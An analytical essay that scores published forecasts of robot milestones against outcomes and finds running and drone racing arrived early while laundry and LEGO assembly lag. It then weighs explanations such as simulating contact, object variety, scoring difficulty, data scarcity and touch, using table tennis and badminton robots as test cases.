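Robots reached the running milestone before its median forecast date, but they still haven't reached the laundry milestone, years after its own. This could suggest that forecasters underestimate progress in locomotion and overestimate it in manipulation. The table below lists the dated forecasts that can be scored. Leads for unfinished tasks are calculated as of early December 2026. For the achievements in the last four rows, nobody seems to have published a date in advance.

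| Task | Kind | Forecaster and date | Median | Arrival | Lead (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-kilometre race | Locomotion | 2016 survey, pooled | early 2028 | April 2026 | +1.9 |
| 5-kilometre race | Locomotion | 2016 survey, gave years | mid-2026 | April 2026 | +0.1 |
| 5-kilometre race | Locomotion | 2016 survey, gave probabilities | about 2031 | April 2026 | about +5 |
| 5-kilometre race | Locomotion | 2022 survey, gave years | 2032 | April 2026 | about +6 |
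| Beat champion drone pilots | Locomotion | Gury, October 2019 | 2023 | June 2022 (April 2025 without motion capture) | +1.0 (−1.8) |
| Fold laundry | Manipulation | 2016 survey, pooled | early 2022 | not yet | −4.8 |
| Fold laundry | Manipulation | 2016 survey, gave years | late 2021 | not yet | −5.0 |
| Fold laundry | Manipulation | 2019 survey, pooled | late 2025 | not yet | −1.1 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Manipulation | 2016 survey, pooled | late 2024 | not yet | −2.1 |
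| Assemble any LEGO set | Manipulation | 2016 survey, gave years | mid-2026 | not yet | −0.5 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Manipulation | 2019 survey, pooled | late 2026 | not yet | −0.1 |
| Most of Holson's household challenges | Manipulation | Holson, September 2025 | early 2027 | December 2025 | +1.2 |
| Humanoid backflip | Locomotion | none | – | 2017 | – |
| Learned walking on rough ground | Locomotion | none | – | 2020 | – |
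| Four-legged parkour by onboard camera | Locomotion | none | – | 2023 | – |
| Warehouse picking near human speed | Manipulation | none | – | by 2026 | – |

The 12 leads come from only five tasks, and all four leads for the race depend on one robot's half marathon.

### A reversal among three tasks

In aggregate, respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey expected robots to manage laundry first, then LEGO, then the race. Robots have managed only the race, the task expected last. But only one of the three tasks is locomotion, so even if the kind of task made no difference, there would be a one-in-three chance of running being the furthest ahead of its forecast.

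The probabilities that respondents gave are more informative than the order. One group gave the race a median 30% chance of being feasible within ten years, laundry 55% and LEGO 57.5%. Those ten years ended in mid-2026. "Feasible" allows a lab another year to do the task, so laundry and LEGO could still count if a robot manages them by mid-2027. If none does, only the race will have come true. Treating the tasks as independent, the probability of that outcome was

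0.30 × (1 − 0.55) × (1 − 0.575) = 5.7%

This was the least likely of the eight possible combinations. The most likely, at 22%, was that laundry and LEGO would become feasible and the race would not.

The Brier score for the three tasks would be 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Swapping the probabilities for the race and laundry would lower it to 0.21. The respondents who gave years did worse, at 0.44, because they gave laundry a 90% chance within ten years. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among all 32 tasks in 2023, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas of AI would progress fastest, but they apparently did not know which parts of robotics would.

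Those scores use medians, and individual answers varied widely. For the two tasks where Zhang and colleagues give the spread, the middle half of the answers ran from 27% to 90% for laundry and from 30% to 89% for LEGO. The scores also don't show why the forecasts were wrong, because they would be the same whether forecasters had misjudged locomotion in general or a few companies had put unusual effort into running.

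Adding drone racing and the household challenges gives five tasks. The pooled 2016 forecasts rank them by lead in this order: the race, the household challenges, drone racing, LEGO and laundry. The two locomotion tasks, the race and drone racing, come first and third. Two tasks can be placed among five in ten ways, and only two of those, first and second or first and third, are at least this favourable, so chance would produce such a result one time in five.

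That figure depends on some debatable choices. If we use the forecasts of the 2016 respondents who gave years, locomotion ranks second and third, and it would rank at least that high by chance four times in ten. If we also date the drones' arrival to the April 2025 contest, locomotion ranks second and fourth, and it would rank at least that high by chance six times in ten.

The comparison among the three survey tasks is just as sensitive:

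| Forecast used | Race | LEGO | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, pooled | +1.9 | −2.1 | −4.8 |
| 2016, gave years | +0.1 | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| 2016, gave years, counting only an actual 5-kilometre race | −0.5 | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| 2016, gave probabilities | about +5 | below −0.5 | below −0.5 |
| 2022, gave years | about +6 | not yet due | not yet due |

Running's advantage over LEGO is largest, at more than five years, with the forecasts of the 2016 respondents who gave probabilities. It disappears in the third row, where a strict scorer rejects the half marathon as a substitute and both tasks are half a year overdue. Running keeps an advantage over laundry in every row where laundry was due, but the size varies. Laundry is five years late by the forecasts of respondents who gave years, while those who gave probabilities thought it only slightly more likely than not by mid-2026. The 2019 survey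 can't be used for either comparison because it left out the race.

The survey record is much stronger evidence that researchers misjudged running relative to laundry than of a general split between locomotion and manipulation.

### Remembering the surprises

Three of the four achievements without forecasts involve locomotion. Their reputation for arriving early comes from people's memories, and people remember the robots that surprised them. Exhibitors also choose what the public sees. According to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots move from demonstrations to real-world applications* (2026), companies at earlier World Robot Conferences in Beijing concentrated on running and jumping. The August 2026 show, with 373 companies, was the first to emphasise inspecting facilities, sorting goods, folding laundry and cooking.

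The best protection against this kind of selection is a list of forecasts fixed before the results were known, such as the 2016 survey or Rodney Brooks's list of January 2018. Brooks's list covers everyday movement as well as dexterous hands. He predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He also predicted that before 2025 nobody would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel the last 10 yards from a vehicle to inside the front door.

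In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reported that he had seen neither. He now doubts that anyone will deploy the delivery robot this decade. He judged his predictions slightly too optimistic overall, although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic. His dates are lower limits, so leads can't be calculated from them. He also doesn't count small four-legged robots as home robots, partly because he considers them unsafe around children. Even so, the ability to get around a house did not arrive early on his list, which nobody selected for its successes.

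At least one forecast about running went against the robots. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will humans run a two hour marathon before humanoid robots?* gave humans a 32% chance of getting there first. At the end of that month, Sabastian Sawe of Kenya ran the London Marathon in 1:59:30 (Physics World, 2026), while no humanoid appears to have run a full marathon that fast. A week earlier, Lightning had run a half marathon at a pace equivalent to a full marathon in 1:40:52. Robots were probably fast enough to win, but nobody had entered one that fast in a full marathon. A forecast tied to a public event can therefore miss the early arrival of an ability.

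### Was running always going to be easy?

After Lightning's half marathon, several roboticists described running as the easier problem. In *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (Scientific American, 2026), Alan Fern of Oregon State University said there was "no scientific advance" in how the robots walked or ran, and credited engineering and investment. Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan said people are biased towards thinking that a record half marathon is harder than folding laundry.

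This was clearly not obvious to the machine-learning researchers who made forecasts in 2016 and 2022, and people who followed the first Beijing half marathon were not confident either. *Humanoid robot breaks human marathon record before 2027?* (Baldo, 2025), a Manifold market opened the same month as that race, had generous rules that allowed remote control, battery changes and help after a fall. Traders put the chance at 53% in May 2025 but 25% by July. Nine months later, Lightning beat the human half-marathon record.

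This market is weak evidence. It had fewer than 30 traders, and one of them warned that Baldo had settled earlier markets wrongly. Traders also had to allow for the chance that nobody would hold a suitable marathon. Still, a price of 25% is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone knew running was easy.

Fern has a better claim than most to have known, because he helped build Cassie, which ran 5 kilometres in 2021. His collaborator Jonathan Hurst told *Scientific American* that perhaps only six people in robotics grasped at the time that reinforcement learning could really control a robot. Hurst was speaking five years later, so hindsight may have coloured his account too. But if he is roughly right, a few specialists had good reason in 2021 to expect fast running, and the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 had not yet learned what those specialists knew. The 2022 survey's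 error of about six years would then have more to do with whom the survey reached than with locomotion.

Some amateur forecasters eventually rated running as more likely than dexterous work. In Manifold's *Which peak human skills will smart robots have by 2026?*, traders at one point gave humanoids a 74% chance of running at 20 kilometres per hour by the end of 2026, and a 20% chance of highly dexterous work such as stitching or assembling small components. Lightning averaged about 25 kilometres per hour, so the speed forecast came true. The target was still far less demanding than a world record, since a 5-kilometre race at 20 kilometres per hour takes 15 minutes.

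### One good run against a day's work

The race and the laundry task also set different standards. A single robot has to win the race once. More than 100 teams entered the 2026 half marathon, and if each had had an independent 5% chance of beating the record, the chance that at least one would do so was

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

A laundry robot has to fold one garment after another, all different, at a shop employee's speed, so one with a 5% success rate would be useless.

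The robots had also rehearsed the route, and when Lightning hit a barricade and fell, its handlers stood it up again. Brooks told *Scientific American* that the race was "a stupid publicity stunt", like racing horses against cars. He objects that people see a robot perform one feat and assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same. He said it would be amazing if a robot could run safely through a crowd.

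The race was harder in another respect, because the robot had to beat the fastest people in the world, while laundry required it only to match an average shop employee. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, but the household challenges give some idea. Holson accepted a single slow success, and by that standard manipulation had a lead of 1.2 years, slightly longer than drone racing's. Much of the apparent split may exist because forecasters asked for one good run from locomotion but a day's work from manipulation.

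### Contests and ordinary service

Perhaps the better division is between contests and everyday use. The race, drone racing, the household challenges and LEGO each need one success under arranged conditions. Laundry is the only one of the five tasks with a standard taken from ordinary work, and it has the worst lead. But a single everyday task would come last among five by chance one time in five, the same probability as for the locomotion split on the pooled forecasts. The household challenges also fit the locomotion split poorly, because they were early although they are manipulation, and LEGO fits the contest split poorly, because it is late although one completed set might be enough.

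Robots already in service provide a separate check. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how far robots had got with them. All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot use: carrying a person through a building, delivering food and inspecting things underwater. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had. If four of the 14 tasks had reached that stage at random, all three navigation tasks would be among them with probability

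(4 × 3 × 2) ÷ (14 × 13 × 12) = 1.1%

This split is much clearer than anything in the forecasting record, although Rivière and Denain chose tasks partly for the evidence available. However, it concerns robots' actual progress rather than what people expected. Even if manipulation is much harder than navigation, forecasters could have judged both correctly.

Very few of these machines walk. The wheelchairs at Tokyo's Narita Airport roll, and so do the delivery robots that Uber Eats has used in parts of Japan for nearly two years. Others fly or swim. The main exceptions are the four-legged robots that the delivery company Just Eat uses in Britain. Some four-legged robots can reach 15 kilometres per hour, but even the best last only about two hours on a charge.

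Humanoids have made less progress in ordinary work than on the track. Companies shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year to that point, according to figures from the market analysts Counterpoint Research reported by the news site HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Hurst's company, Agility Robotics, spent much of two years getting its humanoid, Digit, to operate safely in a warehouse.

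The emergency stop is one obstacle to having walking humanoids work near people. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on whoever pressed it. Brooks predicts that walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to work close to people until at least 2036 unless somebody invents new mechanical systems. He also argued in January 2026 that humanoid acrobatics involve no real-time sensing. That is an overstatement, since humanoids have used cameras and laser scanners to adapt to boxes and stairs, but climbing stairs in a test is much easier than walking through a stranger's cluttered hallway.

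The record therefore partly supports both divisions. Moving on wheels or propellers is ahead of handling objects, and racing on legs is ahead of walking in everyday service. Nobody seems to have published a median forecast date for robots walking in everyday service, so it is impossible to say whether that is late.

### What forecasters expect now

A larger set of forecasts could settle more of this, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a promising source. It asks AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and proven forecasters for new predictions every month. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a recent round covered robotics. The institute's summary of the spring 2026 round contains no robot forecasts, but it shows that LEAP can follow many of the same people over time. 264 of its experts and top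 forecasters completed both the first and the eighth rounds, compared with five people who could be followed over time on laundry in the 2019 survey.

LEAP's first round included a question about movement, which asked what share of American ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The answer will depend on regulation and investment as well as on how well the cars drive.

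Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, has a robotics series for Epoch AI. *Questions by exmateriae* lists the estimates from early December 2026. In it, 85 forecasters gave a 50% chance that some country's armed forces will deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031. Metaculus's estimate in June was 40%. Forecasters noted that total production, then about 80,000, was doubling every ten months, but also that the robots struggle in mud. Another 12 people expected drones to make up to 500 million deliveries in their busiest year before 2031.

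For manipulation, 16 forecasters expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. That is about eight years earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a robot to be able to wire a house. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which draws on Metaculus and Manifold, gave an 84% chance that robots will fold laundry for consumers, apparently by the start of 2031. It also gave an 81% chance that a robot will pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test, apparently by the end of 2028. The test requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee.

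Forecasts for household robots have moved in both directions. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…*, the forecast for a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs under $20,000 was 45% in October 2025 and later reached 74%. The forecast on Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% by that December. Both movements could be reasonable, because the Manifold question requires reliability and the Metaculus question requires a low price.

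Sales forecasts look more optimistic. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters expected people to buy 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. If the third-quarter rate continues, companies will ship about 54,000 humanoids of all kinds in 2026. For the total to reach 3.47 million, annual shipments would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year, and every robot would have to go to a home.

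These questions are hard to compare because the locomotion forecasts are mostly about what armies and delivery companies will buy, while several of the manipulation forecasts are about what robots will be able to do. A better comparison would use the same standard for both, such as crossing 100 unfamiliar homes without a fall and clearing the table in 100 unfamiliar homes without a breakage. A few such questions would be enough. With three independent tasks of each kind, every locomotion task would rank ahead of every manipulation task by chance only one time in 20, and with four of each, one time in 70.

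## Why running and flying yielded before handling objects

Robots outran people and beat champion drone pilots before they could fold laundry as fast as a shop employee. Roboticists usually attribute this order to the simulators, the variety of objects, the difficulty of scoring a chore, the shortage of data, or the robots' hands. These explanations overlap, but some tasks fit one and not another, so comparing tasks helps show how much each explains.

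### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people inherit highly developed abilities to do both and don't notice how much work their brains do. Abstract reasoning is recent and seems difficult mainly because people are not very good at it.

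Moravec's paradox can't explain why robots could run before they could do laundry, because it predicts that both are hard for machines. Moravec himself put mobility among the hard skills. He also reasoned that older skills are harder to reproduce in machines, so walking should have been harder than handling objects, because animals with backbones have walked on land for over 350 million years, much longer than primates have had grasping hands. The paradox may explain why people thought a laundry robot was close, but by the same logic they would have expected a running robot too soon as well.

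### Contact is hard to simulate

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but is "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. When a robot handles an object, the contact between edges and surfaces keeps shifting, the materials bend slightly, and friction depends on microscopic bumps. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

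Friction illustrates the problem. A surface can resist a sideways force of up to about μ*N*, where *N* is the force pressing the two surfaces together and μ is the coefficient of friction. To hold a glass of mass *m* between two fingers, each finger must press with at least

*N* = *mg* / 2μ

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a 0.3-kilogram glass, that is 2.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, but 5.9 newtons if water on the glass lowers μ to 0.25. A policy that learned to press with 4 newtons in a simulator set to the higher value would drop the wet glass. Squeezing harder would solve this, but the same grip would crush a paper cup. Walking usually leaves more room for error. The robot's weight presses its feet down, and as long as the sideways force stays well below the limit, the exact value of μ hardly matters.

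The early results fit this explanation. OpenAI's robot hand was still unreliable after thousands of years of simulated practice, while ANYmal learned to climb stairs in about a month of simulation.

But a policy can work even if the simulator it was trained in is inaccurate. Lee and colleagues simulated only rigid ground, and their robot walked through mud and snow. Kaufmann and colleagues' simulator calculated the forces on a racing drone inaccurately, and they corrected it with about 50 seconds of real flight. So the size of error a task can tolerate and how easily engineers can measure that error each matter at least as much as the simulator's accuracy. A short flight was enough to correct the model of one drone on one course, but engineers who measure one shirt learn little about the next.

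### One body, many objects

A robot's body stays nearly the same from day to day, and Hwangbo and colleagues needed only a few minutes of recordings to model ANYmal's joints. A household robot, however, constantly has to handle objects that nobody has measured, and a single shirt can crumple in countless ways. The ground varies too, but a foot is affected only by the height, slope and grip of the patch it lands on.

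In laundry tests by the company Sunday, a model with no general training mostly failed in unfamiliar settings, while one trained on all of the company's data did not. With enough data, a model can therefore handle at least this much variety in settings.

However, the variety of objects can't explain every failure. OpenAI's hand handled only one kind of object and still failed on most of the hardest scrambles. LEGO pieces come in a fixed range of precisely made shapes, and robots still can't assemble arbitrary sets.

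### Scoring a folded shirt

Walking is easy to reward because a program can compare the robot's speed with the commanded speed 50 times a second, which gives the training algorithm almost immediate feedback. A formula for a well-folded shirt is much harder to write, and a half-folded shirt is harder still to score, since a necessary step may make it look worse. The robotics company Sunday had two people grade its robot's folds.

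This explanation is weaker than it appears. Placing a LEGO brick and turning a key are still not easy to learn, even though a camera can check whether the brick is in the right place or the key has turned. Researchers have also found ways around the problem, such as Physical Intelligence's network that estimates how many steps remain in a job.

Motion tracking avoided the same problem for acrobatics because a recording specifies where every part of the robot should be. But a robot that copies a person's hand movements when handling a shirt may put its hands in the right place and still leave the shirt in the wrong one.

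### The 100,000-year data gap

Without a reliable simulator, the experience has to come from the real world. Goldberg estimates that people would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. He cites a calculation by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Text alone gives a similar figure if we assume 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.75 words per token, and a person who reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

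- 15 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words
- 11.25 trillion words ÷ 240 per minute = 46.9 billion minutes
- 46.9 billion minutes ÷ 525,600 per year = about 89,000 years

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of data, which many people and robots working in parallel had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

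This assumes that collection never speeds up. If companies collected one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount they collected each year, the total would pass 100,000 years in the 17th year. If they collected ten times as much each year, it would pass that mark in the sixth. Dyna Robotics has already trained a model on over a million hours of video, or about 114 years, but the video shows people and includes no robot commands.

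The estimate also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot data, and the result depends heavily on that choice of unit. Someone reading 240 words a minute takes in about 5 tokens a second. A robot with seven motors in each of two arms, receiving 50 commands a second for each motor, produces 700 numbers a second even without its camera images. Comparing tokens with these numbers, instead of hours with hours, shrinks the gap by a factor of about 130, to less than 800 years. This count overstates how much information the robot data contains, because most of the numbers barely differ from the ones before.

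Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as chatbots. Physical Intelligence's model learned most of its household tasks with just hours of new data per task, but only because it had already learned from other robot tasks.

The variety of data matters as well as the quantity. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. That is 22 times as much as the dataset in his estimate, but it all comes from one kind of job.

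Locomotion researchers hardly faced this problem. Rudin and colleagues' simulator produced experience about 2,500 times faster than real time. At that rate, one graphics card could generate 100,000 years of walking in about 40 years, and 500 cards could do it in about a month. Manipulation data is therefore scarce partly because simulators are unreliable. If they simulated contact well enough, most of the gap could disappear.

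Goldberg agrees that data-driven methods will eventually prevail. He accepts the argument of Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, that general methods which use more computation keep outperforming systems built on human knowledge, but he disagrees about how long this will take. He recommends conventional engineering, with separate modules that people can test and repair, to make robots reliable enough to sell. The robots would then collect data while they worked, as Ambi's machines and Waymo's taxis do. This plan is sensible, though it is also his own company's business model.

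Others expect data to close the gap much sooner. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA believe humanoids trained much as chatbots are will perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg thought videos would be of limited help because software can't recover precise finger movements from flat images. Companies have partly avoided that problem by recording people in sensor gloves. Sunday's success in unfamiliar rooms supports the optimists' view that data can help robots handle varied settings, but it doesn't show that more data will bring robots up to human speed.

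### Touch and fingers

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, so more of it won't help. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but in each case engineers first put the signal into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, divide sound into short frames and frequency bands using techniques from the telephone industry. People had spent a long time developing ways to store and transmit speech, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to record touch and play it back.

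Brooks illustrates how much hands depend on touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks also thinks most robots are learning the wrong thing. A typical policy turns the latest sensor readings directly into an action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

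Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One pointed out that the woman had learned to light matches with her sense of touch and then lost it, whereas a program that never had touch could learn to rely on other signals. Brooks replied that he objected only to training with ordinary cameras alone. Physical Intelligence's robots later did roughly what the reader described when they used keys with the help of wrist cameras. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that many manual jobs would still be beyond her, because without touch nobody can reach into a bag and identify the objects inside. A third reader noted that language models became fluent without direct experience of the world, which many sceptics had thought impossible.

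The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light the match. The experiment suggests that losing touch makes a person much slower and clumsier, but not necessarily unable to do the task. Robots that fold laundry are also slow, but nobody has shown that a lack of touch is the cause, and folding needs less touch than most chores.

Brooks's other complaint is that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industry, which still mostly uses suction cups and a two-jawed gripper design from the 1960s. This probably rules out some jobs. But whenever a person successfully teleoperates a robot through a chore, that proves the robot's hands can do it. Two-fingered grippers are good enough to fold laundry, at least, though not quickly.

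Brooks expects that it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity. The humanoids that plug in connectors at the battery maker CATL would prove him wrong if they prove profitable.

### Table tennis

A table tennis robot has to control another object, but it uses a rigid racket fixed to its arm and needs no fingers. All the explanations except Moravec's paradox predict that it will succeed. The ball is always 40 millimetres wide, touches the racket only for an instant, and either lands on the table or doesn't. The robot can also practise endlessly in a simulator.

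Google DeepMind's table tennis robot, a commercial arm on rails, played at an amateur level, beating novices but not experts, according to Alvy's *Un proyecto para construir un robot que juegue al tenis de mesa* (2025). Sony AI built its own arm, Ace, which played much better. In April 2025 Ace beat elite players but not professionals. Between February and April 2026 it won at least one match against seven of eight professionals, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Miu Hirano, a former world number five, lost all her matches against Ace and thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. Ace lost every match to one of the four men it faced and most of its matches to another. Five of the nine match sessions had no outside umpires.

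Ace's policy learned to rally entirely in simulation, so the simulator had to be very accurate. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, calculated that tilting the racket by an extra 0.003 radians (0.17 degrees) would move the ball's landing point by 10 centimetres. Their model of the arm predicted the racket's angle with an average error of 0.0009 radians and its position with an error of 0.06 centimetres, well within their target of 0.4 centimetres.

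The ball was harder to model. Project leader Peter Dürr explains in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that the simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so some of Ace's returns that landed on the simulated table flew too far in reality. The engineers improved the simulator with data from matches against increasingly strong players. Real data mattered here too, but mainly for correcting a model of one ball, one table and one racket.

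Ace also had an advantage in sensing. It follows the ball with 12 cameras around the court and responds in about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player. Dürr says earlier projects, including DeepMind's, did much less to optimise their sensing and hardware.

Humanoids have mostly needed outside cameras as well. The robot in *HITTER* (2025) sustained table tennis rallies of up to 106 shots with people. At the August 2026 robot games, the table tennis humanoids had no vision of their own and used ten cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). Qianlong reports that the winning team had started with an arm on a rail and transferred its software to a humanoid in only about ten days, although some rival robots barely moved their legs. By November, two robots at a Shanghai trade fair had managed a 142-shot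 rally, shown in Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026).

These were mostly cooperative rallies, which are much easier than matches. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, had a Unitree G1 play complete games to 11 points against a recreational player, again with external tracking. They trained one policy to hit the ball to a chosen spot and another to choose the spot. In simulation, a player using both policies won 73% of points against an opponent that always aimed away from the other player, and 89% against one that always aimed at the centre.

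Footwork was a problem in tennis, where the robot has to cover far more ground. A humanoid fell on its back when the former tennis champion Zheng Jie sent it from side to side with a high ball, according to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026). The robot got up within seconds.

### Badminton with onboard vision

Badminton is a harder test if the robot has to walk and carry its own camera. Ma, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators*, mounted an arm and a racket on ANYmal and trained a single policy to control all 18 joints. The main explanations again predict success, since a shuttlecock flies in a way that is easy to simulate:

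*d***v**/*dt* = **g** − |**v**|**v**/*L*

Here **v** is the shuttlecock's velocity, **g** is gravity, and *L* is a length that describes its air resistance, which the team measured as 4.1 metres. At 20 metres per second, air resistance slows the shuttlecock by 20² ÷ 4.1, or about 98 metres per second squared, ten times the effect of gravity. *L* alone is enough to describe this effect, while a crumpled shirt would take more than one number to describe.

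The reward was also simple, based mainly on the racket's position, angle and speed at each hit. Training on one graphics card came close to its best result in under five hours, though the team usually continued for a day or two.

The robot returned shots from amateur players in rallies of up to ten shots. Its fastest swing was 12 metres per second, compared with 20 to 30 for amateurs. At around that speed, the racket was off target by an average of 11.7 centimetres, slightly more than the distance from the racket's centre to its edge. That error is equivalent to swinging about a hundredth of a second early or late.

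Seeing the shuttlecock was a major difficulty. The robot needed about 0.36 seconds after an opponent's hit to predict where the shuttlecock would go, which left about 0.65 seconds to reach it. Ordinary teacher-student training would not have helped much, because a teacher that is always given the shuttlecock's position does not need to look at it. Ma and colleagues instead measured the camera's errors and reproduced them in the simulator. The policy then learned to tilt the robot's body upward to keep the shuttlecock in view, in one case for an extra tenth of a second.

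The badminton robot was worst at returning shots that landed behind it. In simulation, this weakness almost disappeared when the robot had perfect information about the shuttlecock. This suggests that the robot was partly limited by perception, a factor the usual explanations leave out. Perception also mattered in drone racing, where policies with external tracking beat champions more easily than those that relied on onboard cameras.

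### Carrying and pushing while walking

Once a humanoid has a firm grip on a load, the load mainly adds weight, which a simulator can represent as a force on each hand. So if contact is the main difficulty, carrying things should be much easier than picking them up.

The results mostly fit this explanation. Kumar and colleagues' four-legged robot walked with a load equal to its own weight. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's humanoid could hold 6 kilograms but could lift a box only by repeating a recorded movement. In the relay at the August games, passing the baton probably slowed the robots far more than carrying it did.

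Pushing a door is fairly predictable because the hinges let it move in only one way. IHMC Robotics' humanoid has already done it. A loose box should be harder to push because friction with the floor affects how it slides and turns.

### Which explanations hold up

The racket sports show that robots can control another object very well when its behaviour is easy to simulate. They can't show which explanation matters most, because nearly all the explanations predict the same result. The three manipulation tasks at the bottom of this table are more informative. Access to unlimited practice has no column because it mostly follows from the first column.

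| Task | Contact easy to simulate | Known objects | Easy to score | Possible without touch or fingers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Faster than human records |
| Table tennis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wins against professionals |
| Badminton | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ten-shot rally with amateurs |
| Rubik's Cube in one hand | No | Yes | Yes | No | 20% of the hardest scrambles |
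| LEGO sets | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not done |
| Laundry | No | No | No | Mostly | Reliable but slow |

The cube and LEGO tasks use known objects and are easy to score, so neither object variety nor scoring can explain why they are hard. Physical contact and robot hands are more likely explanations, although LEGO is weak evidence because so few people have tried it.

Folding laundry looks hard by three of the four measures, but robots now do it reliably because they learn by imitation, which doesn't require a simulator. Poor simulation of contact is therefore an obstacle to handling objects only when robots are trained in simulation.

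But imitation may explain why robots are so slow at laundry. A running or table tennis robot can practise in simulation until it is faster than any person, while a robot that copies demonstrations learns the pace of its operators, who often work through clumsy equipment that gives them no sense of touch. Practice on the real machines has already made Physical Intelligence's robots more productive. If such practice keeps making them faster, the shortage of usable practice will look like the main reason that handling objects fell behind. If it doesn't, the case for better hands and a sense of touch will be much stronger.
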